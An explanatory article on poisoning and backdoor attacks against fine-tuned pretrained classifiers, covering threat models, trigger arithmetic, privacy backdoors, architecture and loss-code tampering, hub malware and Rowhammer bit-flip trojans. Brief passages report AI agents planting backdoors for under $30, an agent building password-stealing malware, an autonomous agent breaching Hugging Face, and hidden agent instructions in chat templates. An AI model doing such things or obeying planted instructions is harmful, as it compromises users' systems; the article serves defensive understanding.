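# Poisoning attacks on fine-tuned pretrained models: what the attacker controls and how inputs trigger errors

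## What is fine-tuning, and what does it mean to poison it?

Fine-tuning means taking a neural network already trained on a large general dataset, called the pretrained model, and training it further on a smaller dataset for one task. The task is often classification, which means assigning each input to one of a fixed list of classes, for example identifying the traffic sign in an image from a car's camera. Poisoning means tampering with training data or model weights before deployment so that the finished model makes errors. Fine-tuning is vulnerable to this because people usually start from weights that strangers trained, and often use data that strangers collected or labelled. A person or organisation can therefore do everything properly and still deploy a tampered classifier, in which case the research literature calls them the victim.

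The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) dates the first known poisoning attack, on a system that generated signatures for computer worms, to 2006. It dates the first backdoor poisoning attack, on image classifiers, to 2017. It also warns that organisations become more exposed to such attacks as they rely more on pretrained models.

### The two parts of a classifier

A classifier of this sort has a feature extractor and a head. The feature extractor, written f, turns an input x into a list of numbers, the feature vector f(x). Papers also call it the encoder, the backbone or the teacher. The classifier head turns the feature vector into one score for each class. In the simplest case the head is a single linear layer:

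z = W f(x) + b

Here W holds one row of weights per class, b holds one constant per class (the bias), and z is the list of scores. Each score is a weighted sum of the features plus a constant. A function called softmax then converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z_1) + exp(z_2) + … )

Training lowers the cross-entropy loss, which for one example is −ln p_y, where p_y is the probability the model gives to the labelled class y. The loss is near zero when p_y is near one and grows without limit as p_y approaches zero.

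A toy classifier has two classes, stop signs and speed-limit signs, and three features. Its extractor maps every stop sign to (2, 0, 0) and every speed-limit sign to (0, 2, 0). The third entry is zero on all ordinary inputs. The head's weights are (1, 0, 0) for stop and (0, 1, 0) for speed limit, and both biases are zero. A stop sign scores 2 for stop and 0 for speed limit, so softmax gives "stop" a probability of e² / (e² + 1) = 7.39 / 8.39, or about 0.88. If the picture is labelled correctly, the loss is 0.13. If somebody has labelled it as a speed limit, the loss is 2.13, and training will adjust the weights to reduce it.

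The third feature has no influence here because both rows of W have a zero in that position. A feature vector of (2, 0, 5) would get the same scores as (2, 0, 0). Real extractors produce hundreds or thousands of features per input.

### Why people reuse pretrained models

Most of the compute goes into training the extractor. Meta's DINOv3 is a family of image feature extractors trained on about 1.7 billion unlabelled pictures. In *DINOv3*, Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025) report that training the largest model once takes 61,440 GPU-hours, or seven years on a single GPU, and 47 megawatt-hours of electricity. They also show that one frozen copy can serve many tasks, with only small task-specific parts trained on top.

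Labels are also scarce. Tang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *DinoDental*, tested DINOv3 on dental images, which are slow and costly for experts to annotate. One of their classification datasets has 1,317 X-rays, too few to train a large vision model from scratch. Pretraining has long improved accuracy even where labels are plentiful. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, cite a rise from 94% to 98% on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes.

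The cost of training also makes it hard for the victim to check the extractor it receives. A hospital without the money to train its own extractor, for example, can't train one for comparison.

### Head-only training, full fine-tuning and adapters

Head-only training freezes the extractor and updates only W and b. Kumar and many others call this linear probing when the head is one linear layer. It takes little compute because a frozen extractor always gives the same vector for the same image, so the developer can run each image through it once, store the vectors and train the head on them. *CanViT* (2026) describes this routine for five of the smaller DINOv3 models. *Resolution scaling governs DINOv3 transfer performance in chest radiograph classification* (2025) describes a larger head, with two linear layers and about 2.1 million weights, on top of a frozen extractor.

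What the head learns depends entirely on the feature vectors it gets. For one training example, the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights of class k is

(p_k − y_k) f(x)

where y_k is 1 for the labelled class and 0 for the others. Training moves the weights a small step against this gradient. On the toy stop sign, p is 0.88 for stop, so the gradient for the stop row is −0.12 × (2, 0, 0). The first weight in that row goes up a little. The third gets no update from this picture or from any other ordinary picture, because the third feature is always zero and anything multiplied by zero is zero.

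Full fine-tuning lets every weight change, including those of the extractor, so it can fit the new task more closely. In a 2022 study of ten benchmarks, Kumar and colleagues found that, compared with training the head alone, full fine-tuning raised average accuracy from 83% to 85% on test data resembling the fine-tuning data but lowered it from 66% to 59% on data from a different source. They think this happens because fine-tuning changes the features of inputs like those in the fine-tuning data more than the features of other inputs, so the head no longer suits the others. Training the head first and then all the weights together largely fixed the problem. Newer extractors have since overtaken the ones they tested.

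An adapter is a compromise in which the developer keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small set of added ones. The best-known form, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), adds the product of two much thinner matrices to a large weight matrix and trains only the thin ones. Tang and colleagues compared all three approaches on the same DINOv3 extractor, using X-rays to identify which lower wisdom teeth a patient has, with four possible answers.

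| Form of fine-tuning | Weights trained | Accuracy | Average recall per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head only | about 14,000 | 78.0% | 43.9% |
| LoRA adapter | about 3 million | 90.5% | 84.0% |
| Full | about 303 million | 91.7% | 84.3% |

The adapter gets nearly all of the benefit while training a hundredth as many weights, and on another dental dataset it did slightly better than full fine-tuning. Training only the head does badly on this task, whose images are quite different from the natural photographs DINOv3 learned from. A victim therefore has practical reasons, unrelated to security, to choose one form of fine-tuning over another. The choice still matters for security because it determines which inherited weights further training can change.

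### Poisoning, backdoors and adversarial examples

The oldest aim of poisoning is to make a model worse overall. NIST calls this availability poisoning, since it deprives people of a working system. In a 2008 demonstration, researchers put long runs of words from legitimate mail into training messages labeled "spam", and the spam filter began to block legitimate mail. Such attacks are damaging but usually easy to notice, because the model does worse on ordinary performance measures.

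A backdoor leaves those figures mostly unchanged. It is a planted behaviour that appears only when an input contains a feature chosen by the attacker, called the trigger. *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (Gao, Doan and colleagues, 2020) gives the standard example of a driving system that recognises stop signs correctly until somebody sticks a Post-it note on one, which it then classifies as an 80 km/h speed limit. The speed limit is the target class, meaning the wrong answer the attacker wants. The attacker has to plant the behaviour before deployment and put the trigger in front of the camera afterwards. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) uses this need to act at both stages to distinguish backdoors from attacks that change only the training data. Some of those training-only attacks are also narrow, and make the model err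 on a few chosen inputs or on one class without a trigger.

To make an adversarial example, the attacker leaves a sound classifier unchanged and alters the input until the prediction changes. In the toy classifier, the attacker might alter the picture of a stop sign so that its feature vector moves from (2, 0, 0) to (0.9, 1.1, 0). The stop-sign score is then 0.9 and the speed-limit score 1.1, so the untampered head predicts "speed limit" with a probability of 0.55. The attacker has to move the features across a boundary learned without tampering, and usually has to work out a new alteration for each picture. With a backdoor, the attacker picks a convenient trigger in advance and can reuse it on many pictures.

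A universal adversarial patch is a single pattern that fools an untampered model on many inputs. Gao and colleagues call it a "ghost" backdoor because its effect looks like a trigger's, although nobody planted one. They note that, unlike a planted trigger, the patch depends on the model, so the attacker cannot choose its form freely, and that it usually succeeds less often. A sticker that fools a classifier is therefore not by itself proof of tampering. A victim who had a clean version of the model could get much better evidence by trying the same sticker on it.

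### How researchers measure success

Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary test inputs that the model classifies correctly. An attacker who plants a backdoor wants clean accuracy to stay where it would have been without the attack, so the figure means little unless it is compared with a clean model's. *Backdoor Attacks against Transfer Learning with Pre-trained Deep Learning Models* (2020) therefore reports the difference in accuracy between the tampered model and the genuine one. Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, reproduced an attack that changes 3% of the training labels and no images. Clean accuracy fell from 92.6% to 89.5%, and the model assigned 99.7% of the triggered images from the attacked class to the target class. A victim who had trained only on the poisoned labels would have seen 89.5%, with no clean result to compare it with and no particular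 reason to suspect an attack.

Clean accuracy is even less likely to reveal poisoning when the affected class is rare. *Poisoned Acoustics* (2026) describes a poisoned vehicle classifier for which trucks made up about 3% of the data. Changing 48 training labels made the model classify 95.7% of trucks as cars, without a trigger, while overall accuracy stayed at 87.6%. Even misclassifying every truck could have lowered accuracy by at most about three percentage points. Overall accuracy can also hide failures when there is no attacker. The head-only dental classifier in the table above has an accuracy of 78%, but on average it correctly identifies fewer than half of the images in each class.

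Attack success rate is the share of triggered test inputs that the model assigns to the target class. Gao and colleagues define it over all test inputs, which can mislead because some of those inputs already belong to the target class. Suppose a test set has 100 stop signs and 100 speed-limit signs, and the target class is "speed limit". Without a trigger, the classifier gets every speed-limit sign right and mistakes 5 stop signs for speed-limit signs. Suppose we then add a trigger to all 200 pictures, and it never changes the classifier's answer on a speed-limit sign.

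| Measure | Trigger that does nothing | Trigger that sends 80 stop signs, including those 5, to "speed limit" |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate, all inputs | 105 of 200 = 52.5% | 180 of 200 = 90% |
| Attack success rate, stop signs only | 5 of 100 = 5% | 80 of 100 = 80% |
| Flip rate | 0 of 100 = 0% | 75 of 100 = 75% |

On the first measure, a sticker with no effect counts as a success more than half the time. In general, if a fraction q of the test set belongs to the target class and is still classified that way with the trigger, and the trigger causes a fraction s of the rest to be classified as the target, the attack success rate is q + (1 − q)s. With ten classes of equal size, a useless trigger still scores at least 10%.

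Several papers, including *BITE* (2022), on attacks against text classifiers, remove most of the inflation by leaving out inputs that belong to the target class. The remaining inflation comes from ordinary errors. *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models* (2020) uses a measure named "Label Flip Rate", which counts only inputs from outside the target class but includes those that the model would have got wrong anyway; a clean model scored 4.2% on it. Dey and Islam measured the same effect for pairs of classes. A model trained on clean labels classified 0.1% of triggered trucks as deer but 6.1% of triggered dogs as cats, since dogs and cats look alike. An attack success rate of 7% would therefore suggest poisoning if trucks were classified as deer, but would be only slightly above ordinary error if dogs were classified as cats.

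The flip rate deals with both problems by comparing the predictions for each picture with and without the trigger. It is the share of inputs from other classes whose prediction changes to the target class when the trigger is added. *Behavior Backdoor for Deep Learning Models* (2024) uses a similar measure, counting an input only if the clean model did not already give it the target class, but it divides by the size of the whole test set. On the count above, that would turn 75% into 37.5%, and no attack on that test set could exceed 50%. Success rates from different papers are therefore directly comparable only if their denominators match.

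The results also depend on what counts as a success and which controls are run. *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (2017) counts a success only when the model gives the target class a probability above 0.85, a threshold that the toy classifier's 0.88 for an ordinary stop sign would barely pass. The same paper also tests a wrong trigger, which should never produce the target class. Without this control, a high flip rate could just mean that the classifier mistakes a stop sign with any sticker on it for a speed limit sign.

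## Which parts can an attacker control?

A fine-tuned classifier depends on weights, data and software from several sources. An attacker rarely controls all of these, so researchers begin by stating a threat model: what the attacker can change, what they know and what they want. The table lists the main possibilities and the choice the victim could make to defeat each one.

| What the attacker controls | How they get access | What they need to know | What defeats them |
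|---|---|---|---|
| Head only | The victim deploys somebody else's complete classifier, or an insider edits the file | The classes, and how the extractor represents them | Discarding the head and training a new one |
| Feature extractor only | They publish an altered copy of a popular model, or break into the publisher's account | Roughly what the victim's classes will be, if they want a particular wrong answer; which layers will stay frozen | Getting the extractor from a trusted maker and checking that the file matches the original |
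| Extractor and head | The victim pays them to train the classifier, or downloads it complete | The task and classes, which the victim usually supplies | Training in-house from a trusted extractor |
| Fine-tuning data only | They contribute pictures or labels to a dataset that the victim uses | The task and classes; knowing the extractor helps | Collecting and labelling the data internally |
| Pretraining data only | They publish material where the extractor's maker collects data | What tasks people are likely to use the extractor for | Choosing an extractor whose maker controlled its data |
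| Adapter | They publish a small file of added weights for a popular model | Which model the adapter fits, and the task | Training one's own adapter |
| Model code or architecture | They slip a change into a shared library, or publish a model that comes with its own code | The task and general kind of data for malicious training code; sometimes neither for an altered architecture | Reviewing the code, and loading weights into a standard architecture from a trusted library |

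Most victims train a new head because their task has its own classes. *Privacy Backdoors* (Feng and Tramèr, 2024) describes the head as typically outside the attacker's control because the victim adds it with random starting weights just before fine-tuning. An attacker who controls only the head is therefore mainly a danger to people who deploy a finished classifier unchanged.

Replacing the extractor takes far more resources, so in practice the victim has to decide whose extractor to trust. Comparing the file with a fingerprint published by its maker will expose changes made after publication, but not tampering by the maker or by someone who got into the maker's systems before publication. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) treats establishing a model's origin and establishing its behavior as separate problems, and notes that people may deploy downloaded models without screening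 the weights.

An attacker who can reach only the fine-tuning data needs the victim to accept data from outside. *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, 2020) describes data poisoning as infeasible when the victim generates the data internally or the data is hard to modify, such as footage from secure cameras. With pretraining data, the victim usually has no say in which images are included, and nobody can check by hand all the images used to train an extractor like DINOv3. But an attacker who poisons this data has to act before knowing who the victim will be or what classes the victim will use, and can't be sure that the extractor's maker will keep the poisoned images.

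Adapters are easy to share because they are small. People often merge a downloaded adapter into its base model and deploy the result after a quick check. CrowdStrike's *Supply Chain Risk from Backdoored LoRA Models* (2026) treats adapters as a separate risk and proposes screening them before deployment.

### Outsourced training and downloaded models

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, described two ways in which a user can end up with a tampered network. In the outsourced-training scenario, the user sends training data and a description of the network to a trainer, who returns the weights. The user tests the result on examples that the trainer has never seen, and accepts it if the accuracy reaches some threshold a*. If F_adv is the tampered network and F_honest is the one an honest trainer would have returned, the malicious trainer needs two things:

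accuracy of F_adv on the user's test examples ≥ a*

F_adv(x) ≠ F_honest(x) for every input x that contains the trigger

The trainer can add examples, change labels, alter the training settings or write the weights directly. They can't change the architecture (the arrangement of layers), because the user specified it. Gu and colleagues point out that the simplest backdoor would be a second network that detects the trigger and overrides the first network's answer. The trainer can't add this network to a fixed architecture, so they have to produce the same behaviour using only the weights of the layers the user asked for.

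In the transfer-learning scenario, the user downloads a model from an online repository and fine-tunes it for a different task. The attacker's two conditions are much the same, but they now apply to the network after the user fine-tunes it. The fine-tuned network must be accurate on the new task, and its answers on triggered inputs must differ from those of an honest model fine-tuned the same way.

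A malicious publisher is in a much weaker position than a malicious trainer. The trainer knows the classes and delivers the final head, whereas the publisher may know neither the new classes nor how many there are. When Gu and colleagues tried the transfer scenario, the trigger lowered accuracy but did not produce one chosen wrong answer. However, models in a repository often come with a public test set, which helps the publisher because a tampered model can do well on it and falsely reassure the user. Gu and colleagues also surveyed how people obtained pretrained models in 2017 and found that the usual ways often left room for an attacker to substitute a tampered one.

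### Tampering before release and during fine-tuning

*Backdoor Attacks against Transfer Learning with Pre-trained Deep Learning Models*, by Shuo Wang and colleagues, defines two adversaries to describe how much a malicious publisher can find out about the victim.

A Type I adversary alters the pretrained model before the victim fine-tunes it. They know its architecture and weights but have only "black-box" access to the finished classifier, meaning they can send it inputs and read its answers but can't see inside it. A Type II adversary also gains access to the victim's fine-tuning. They can see and change the finished classifier's weights, and can also change its structure.

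Both adversaries know which pretrained model the victim used and which layers the victim froze. Neither has the original training data, so they use similar public data. That assumption suits medicine. For example, one dataset in the experiments, of brain scans with and without tumours, had only 253 images before the researchers added altered copies.

Knowing which layers will be frozen helps the attacker because those layers compute the same thing in the finished classifier as in the published model. Suppose the victim freezes the first K layers. The later layers receive only layer K's output. If the tampered layers turn a triggered picture into exactly the same numbers as a picture from the target class, the later layers must give both pictures the same answer, however the victim trained them. The attacker can no longer count on this if the victim unfreezes some of the first K layers.

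Wang and colleagues say that a Type I adversary can work out which layers are frozen by sending a few queries to the finished classifier, but this adversary has to alter the pretrained model before that classifier exists. The adversary could guess from common practice, or query an earlier classifier from the same victim and hope that the victim freezes the same layers again. Querying the finished classifier could still help the adversary choose a better trigger. A publisher who hopes to attack many unknown victims has to guess, and will be wrong about some of them.

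The two adversaries also require different defences. A victim can stop a Type I adversary by using a clean copy of the pretrained model. A clean copy does not stop a Type II adversary, who can insert the backdoor during fine-tuning. The victim then has to secure the computers, accounts and staff involved in its own training, which is ordinary information security.

### What the attacker wants

Gu and colleagues call an attack targeted when the attacker specifies the wrong answer. For example, someone trying to get a violent picture past a moderation system needs the answer "safe". In an untargeted attack, any wrong answer is enough. This is easier for a malicious publisher, who can disturb the features of a picture containing the trigger without knowing which classes the victim will use.

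An attacker who wants to cause general damage gains little from controlling a pretrained model, because the victim can choose another. General damage makes more sense as a goal for an attacker who can poison a data stream the victim is committed to using, as in the 2008 spam filter demonstration.

A backdoor can also make a model perform a different task. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov built a model that counts the faces in a photograph and, when the trigger is present, secretly identifies particular people. Its outputs on photographs without the trigger do not reveal the second task.

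### Stealing the fine-tuning data

In an attack with a different aim, Feng and Tramèr altered a pretrained model so that when a victim fine-tuned it, its weights stored some of the victim's private training examples. They call this a privacy backdoor.

The attack uses a basic property of training. Consider one unit inside the network, with the output

h = max(0, w · x + b)

Here x is the unit's input, w is its weights, b is its bias, and g is the rate at which the loss changes with h. If a training example makes h positive, the gradient of the loss is g x with respect to w and g with respect to b. A training step of size η then changes the weights by −ηg x and the bias by −ηg. Dividing the weight change by the bias change gives x, the example itself.

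Suppose a three-pixel image has the values (0.2, 0.9, 0.4), g is 2 and η is 0.1. The weights change by (−0.04, −0.18, −0.08) and the bias by −0.2. Dividing each weight change by the bias change recovers the pixel values. The attacker published the original weights and bias, so they need only the fine-tuned ones to do this calculation.

Fine-tuning takes thousands of steps, however, and later examples would normally change the same weights and blur the record. Feng and Tramèr therefore designed units that shut off after storing one example. The step that stores x changes the unit's value on a later input x′, before the cut-off at zero, by

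−ηg (x · x′ + 1)

Pixel values are never negative, so the bracket is always at least one. If g is positive and large enough, the value falls below zero for every later picture, so the unit's output and gradient are both zero and its weights stop changing. If g is negative, which happens when the model classifies the captured picture correctly, the unit opens further and keeps recording, which usually ruins the stored picture. Feng and Tramèr estimate that g has a usable sign with probability 1 − 1/C for a task with C classes, or nine in ten for the ten classes of CIFAR-10.

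Most of the reconstructed pictures shown for a small network trained on CIFAR-10 are almost indistinguishable from the originals. The attack also recovered dozens of training examples from ViT, an image model, and BERT, a text model. Both models are old, but the arithmetic of a single unit is the same in newer networks. The hard part in a large model is keeping the altered units working throughout training without damaging the useful features around them.

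How much training data an attacker can steal depends on what the victim releases. An attacker who can read the fine-tuned weights can extract whole training examples. One who can only query the model can still tell whether a particular example was in the training data, with 100% accuracy in these experiments, and can recover whole inputs from simple models.

The attack also affected differentially private training, which adds noise to limit how much any single example can influence the model. Developers often choose loose limits because they believe real leakage is well below the theoretical maximum. Feng and Tramèr found that leakage from a tampered model came close to that maximum, so loose limits are unsafe if the developer doesn't trust the starting weights.

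The victim in this attack uses full fine-tuning. Training only the head would defeat the attack, because a unit inside a frozen extractor can't record anything. But freezing keeps every weight of a tampered extractor as the attacker left it, which is ideal for a backdoor meant to cause errors. A victim who doesn't trust an extractor therefore can't protect against both attacks just by choosing whether to freeze it.

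### Backdoors in code and architecture

In the outsourced-training scenario, the architecture was fixed, so the attacker had to hide the backdoor in the weights. When the victim downloads the architecture along with the model, the attacker can also hide it in the architecture. *Backdoor Attack with Invisible Triggers Based on Model Architecture Modification* (Ma, Wei and colleagues, 2024) adds a path to a trained image classifier from the input picture to the feature vector, bypassing the learned layers. The path adds almost nothing for ordinary pictures, but it adds a large number when a picture contains the trigger, which changes the prediction.

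Because the path contains no learned weights, neither head-only training nor full fine-tuning removes it. The attacker can add the path to a finished model without training data or retraining.

It is harder to control which wrong answer comes out. If the path adds the same number A to every feature, a linear head gives class k the score

z_k = w_k · f(x) + b_k + A s_k

where w_k is the row of weights for class k and s_k is the sum of that row. When A is large enough, the class with the largest s_k wins. If the victim trained the head, the attacker doesn't know which class that is. In the toy classifier from the previous section, both rows add up to one, so both scores would rise equally and the answer wouldn't change at all. A real head is unlikely to be so evenly balanced, but an attacker who wants a particular answer still needs to know something about it.

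Ma and colleagues suggest two ways for such a model to reach a victim. The attacker can download a popular model, add the extra path and upload the result in a form that users can't easily inspect. The altered design can also enter through an automated search that assembles a new network from more existing networks than anyone could check by hand. A victim who downloads only the weights and loads them into an architecture from a trusted library doesn't get the extra path.

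Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov considered an attacker who can change only the code that computes the loss during training. This attacker knows the task, the likely architectures and the general kind of data. They never see the training data, the training settings or the finished model, which is why the attack is called blind. The altered code creates triggered examples while training runs and adds a second term to the loss:

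total loss = α₀ × loss on ordinary examples + α₁ × loss on triggered examples

The second term is small when the model gives the attacker's answer to the triggered examples. The blind attacker doesn't run the training, so they can't try different values of α₀ and α₁ until both tasks work. Instead, the code has to compute values that balance the two tasks during training.

Collecting the fine-tuning data internally doesn't stop this attack, because the malicious code generates the poisoned examples. Code review can stop it, and in 2020 Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov considered manual review the only protection that open-source machine-learning libraries had. The automated tests in three popular libraries checked the shape of the loss but not its value.

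### Incidents on model hubs

All the attacks above come from researchers' experiments. Criminals do use model hubs, but mostly for a simpler attack, which is to put malware in a model's files or code so that it runs when somebody loads the model. Microsoft's *detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes this from changing what the model has learned. Ordinary malware scanners are the first defence against malware, but a model whose weights alone have been changed contains no hostile program for them to find.

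In *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, Düzgün (2026) scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face on 26 November 2026. Five of them, or about one in 650,000, contained malicious models, and these five had 2,428 downloads in total. Hugging Face counts downloads, not people, so there may be fewer victims than the title suggests.

Two of the five models carried a Windows program that gives an attacker remote control of a computer. It was at the end of the model file, after the weights, in a section that the software running the model never reads. The other three carried hidden instructions for AI agents in the chat template, a small program that prepares a conversation for a language model. Neither attack used the learned weights. Düzgün also published a tool that rebuilds such files without the malware and leaves the weights unchanged,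 so it would also preserve any backdoor in the weights.

KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) found all five repositories disabled by 29 November, but one of the malicious files was still available from another distributor, Ollama, whose page showed 173 downloads. Disabling the repositories also did not remove the copies people had already downloaded.

ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) describes another case, which the security company JFrog found that month. On 24 November an account published what looked like a version of the language model Llama. Its files contained no working model, only a program for stealing passwords and keys. An AI agent had built the program and tested it on its own machine, so the program stole the agent's own secrets first. Five hours later the same account published a second fake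 with no weights, and Hugging Face showed no warning about it. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories that day, and JFrog found no sign of a real victim.

Other incidents in 2026 also involved malware. Ali (2026), in *Malicious ML Model Report*, found a repository whose files were named like LoRA weights. Loading them ran commands that searched the computer and contacted outside servers. Antipov (2026), in *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму*, reported on fake models that used people's computers to mine cryptocurrency, and one of the most popular contained no neural network.

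A break-in at the hub itself could be more serious, since an intruder might be able to alter a model under its real publisher's name. An autonomous AI agent breached Hugging Face in July 2026. According to Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026), the company had seen no evidence that the attacker tampered with public models or datasets.

There seems to be no publicly confirmed case of a criminal or a government planting a backdoor in the weights of a public model. The closest is PoisonGPT, a demonstration in which a language model altered to give false information looked just like the real one on a public hub. AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* cites it as proof that this has already happened "in the wild", but the demonstration proves only that such a model can get onto a hub, not that anybody has attacked a victim this way.

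The lack of confirmed cases is only weak evidence that there are none, because most known incidents were found by people looking for malware, and a search for malware would miss a backdoor in the weights. Still, there is good reason to think such backdoors are rare. A program that steals passwords can work as soon as somebody loads the file, whereas an attacker benefits from a backdoored classifier only if the victim deploys it, the backdoor survives any fine-tuning, and the attacker can get a triggered input to the classifier.

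### How cheap an attack has become

Planting a backdoor no longer takes much money or expertise. In *TrojanMaxxing*, Dabholkar, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked commercially available AI agents to plant backdoors in five models that take both images and text. Three of the models were content moderators, which classify pictures as safe or unsafe. Each completed run cost less than $30, and the cheapest cost under $10. The runs on the moderators took 1 to 2.5 hours.

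On the three moderation models, the trigger changed the answer to "safe" for 93% to 100% of the pictures that would otherwise have received a different answer. On the two models that read text in images, it produced the attacker's chosen text in 78% to 100% of cases, with the lowest rate on a set of receipts. Scores on ordinary moderation inputs changed by at most 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. Safety filters blocked one combination of agent and model. Dabholkar and colleagues tested the altered models without further fine-tuning, so their success rates don't apply to a victim who fine-tunes the model again.

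*Autonomous Parameter Surgery* (2026) reports an even cheaper attack on small language models, in which an inexpensive AI model planted a backdoor by editing weights. The attack took 16.5 minutes and cost $1.74 on a single consumer graphics card.

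## What can an attacker do with the classifier head alone?

An attacker who controls only the head can make a classifier misclassify pictures that contain a trigger if the unpoisoned extractor already responds to that trigger. In the toy classifier from the first section, the extractor maps a stop sign to (2, 0, 0) and a speed-limit sign to (0, 2, 0), and the head's speed-limit row is (0, 1, 0). The attacker could change that row to (0, 1, 5) and find a sticker that raises the third feature to 1, which would add 5 to the speed-limit score.

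| Picture | Head | Feature vector | Stop score | Speed-limit score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop sign | Tampered | (2, 0, 0) | 2 | 0 |
| Speed-limit sign | Tampered | (0, 2, 0) | 0 | 2 |
| Stop sign with sticker | Tampered | (2, 0, 1) | 2 | 5 |
| Stop sign with sticker | Original | (2, 0, 1) | 2 | 0 |

The tampered head gives the stop sign with the sticker a 0.95 probability of being a speed limit sign. On ordinary pictures its scores are exactly the same as before, because the new weight multiplies a feature that is zero. Testing accuracy on clean pictures therefore can't reveal the change, however large the test set is.

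### What the extractor has to provide

Let v be the planted weight and a the value of the third feature when the sticker is present. A stop sign with the sticker scores va for "speed limit" and 2 for "stop", so the backdoor works only if va is greater than 2. With a weight of 5, the sticker has to raise the feature above 0.4. If the extractor doesn't respond to the sticker, a is zero and the backdoor fails at any weight.

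A larger weight can make up for a weak response to the trigger, but only to a point, because it also amplifies the feature's response to ordinary pictures. In a real extractor, the third feature would rarely be exactly zero on those pictures. If it were usually about 0.05 and the sticker raised it only to 0.1, a weight of 40 would add 4 to the speed-limit score of the triggered stop sign, but it would also add about 2 to that of an ordinary stop sign, enough to make the two classes' scores equal. The attacker needs a feature that the trigger raises far above its usual range.

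In *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2021) found an extractor that didn't meet this condition for some triggers. This face-recognition network responded little to small patterns in the corners of photographs because none of its training pictures had recognisable parts of a face there. The researchers used a watermark as the trigger instead.

An attacker can also choose a feature first and then compute a pattern that raises its value. This makes the condition much easier to meet, but the attacker loses some control over what the trigger looks like.

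Changing a bias is simpler than changing a weight but much less useful, because the bias is added to the score of every picture, with or without a trigger. If the attacker raises the speed-limit bias in the toy classifier to 3, it labels every stop sign a speed limit. If they raise it to 1.9, no ordinary answer changes, but the sticker has to add only a little more than 0.1 to the speed-limit score. A bias can therefore help a planted weight, but it can't single out triggered pictures by itself. In *Facial Misrecognition Systems*, Zehavi, Nitzan and Shamir (2023) describe an earlier attack that only raised the target class's bias. They call it completely "non-stealthy", because the network then misclassified many ordinary pictures too.

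### Flipping bits in the last layer

The best evidence that this works in real networks comes from attacks on models that are already running. Rowhammer corrupts computer memory by repeatedly reading the same rows, which disturbs the charge in neighbouring rows and can flip stored bits. An attacker who can run a program on the victim's machine may be able to change a model's weights this way without touching the model file. According to *Deep TROJ* (2024), earlier backdoor attacks of this kind mainly targeted the last layer.

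*TBT* (Rakin, He and Fan, 2019) changed only last-layer weights belonging to the target class and computed a trigger to activate the features those weights multiply. The attack was tested on ResNet-18, an older image classifier, with the ten-class CIFAR-10 dataset. Changing 84 bits gave an attack success rate of 92%, but clean accuracy fell from 91.9% to 82.3%. Changing 413 bits gave 93% success and 89% clean accuracy. The experiments simulated these changes rather than making them in physical memory.

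The attack's success rate also varied between target classes, from 81% to 99% with the trigger in the bottom right corner. For the worst class, moving the trigger to the top left raised success from 81% to 96%. Rakin and colleagues suspect that the features important to different classes respond to different parts of the image. If so, the low success rates are due more to the extractor's limits than to the head's.

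Li, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection*, showed that changing one bit is enough to plant a trojan. They attacked models that store each weight as a 32-bit floating-point number, made up of a sign, a power of two and a fraction. Changing one bit of the power can turn 0.75 (1.5 × 2⁻¹) into 1.5 (1.5 × 2⁰). Changing a different bit turns 0.75 into about 2.5 × 10³⁸, which would wreck the classifier.

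A weight of 1.5 is only modestly larger than its neighbours, so the attack relies mainly on the trigger. In an example with traffic signs, the trigger raises the feature from 0.1 to 10. The altered weight then contributes 15 to the target class's score, whereas the original would have contributed 7.5. The trigger also raises the other classes' scores through their own weights on the same feature, but by less. Li and colleagues also measured the effects of the altered weight and the trigger separately.

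| Dataset | Classes | Trigger only | Changed bit only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 14.3% | 10.2% | 99.96% |
| German traffic signs | 43 | 4.6% | 3.3% | 99.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 1.4% | 1.3% | 99.9% |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 0.7% | 0.1% | 99.3% |

These rates count all test pictures, so a rate of about 10% on CIFAR-10 means no effect. The changed bit alone has almost no effect, and the trigger alone has little more. Clean accuracy fell by an average of 0.06 percentage points. Li and colleagues also computed universal adversarial patterns, which don't require tampering with the model, but these succeeded only 29% to 56% of the time. The changed bit therefore lets an attacker do much more than they could with an unmodified model.

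Suitable weights are common. The last layer of the CIFAR-10 model has 5,120 weights, and changing a single bit can push any one of 789 of them above 1. Each class has at least 69 of these weights, so an attacker can target any class, although not all of them will make a good backdoor.

The hardware is a bigger obstacle. Li and colleagues consider the practical risk low because the attacker needs a copy of the model and a program running on the same physical machine. *Don't Knock! Rowhammer at the Backdoor of DNN Models* (2021) argues that earlier attacks relied on overly optimistic assumptions about which bits Rowhammer can change. *ROBBIN* (Roy, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extends this criticism to the one-bit attack. Only about 0.05% of memory cells are vulnerable, and hammering also changes bits that the attacker didn't choose. The positions of the vulnerable cells differ from chip to chip,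 so a backdoor that works on one machine may fail on another.

Roy and colleagues therefore map a chip's weak cells first and design the backdoor around all the changes that hammering will cause. They report success rates close to 90% on three chips, with clean accuracy above 83%, but they no longer confine the changes to the last layer. An attacker who only wants to lower a model's accuracy needs far less knowledge. *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* (2026) describes an attack that needs neither the weights nor any data. It cut one model's accuracy from 96.1% to 13.4%, close to the 11.2% that random guessing would give.

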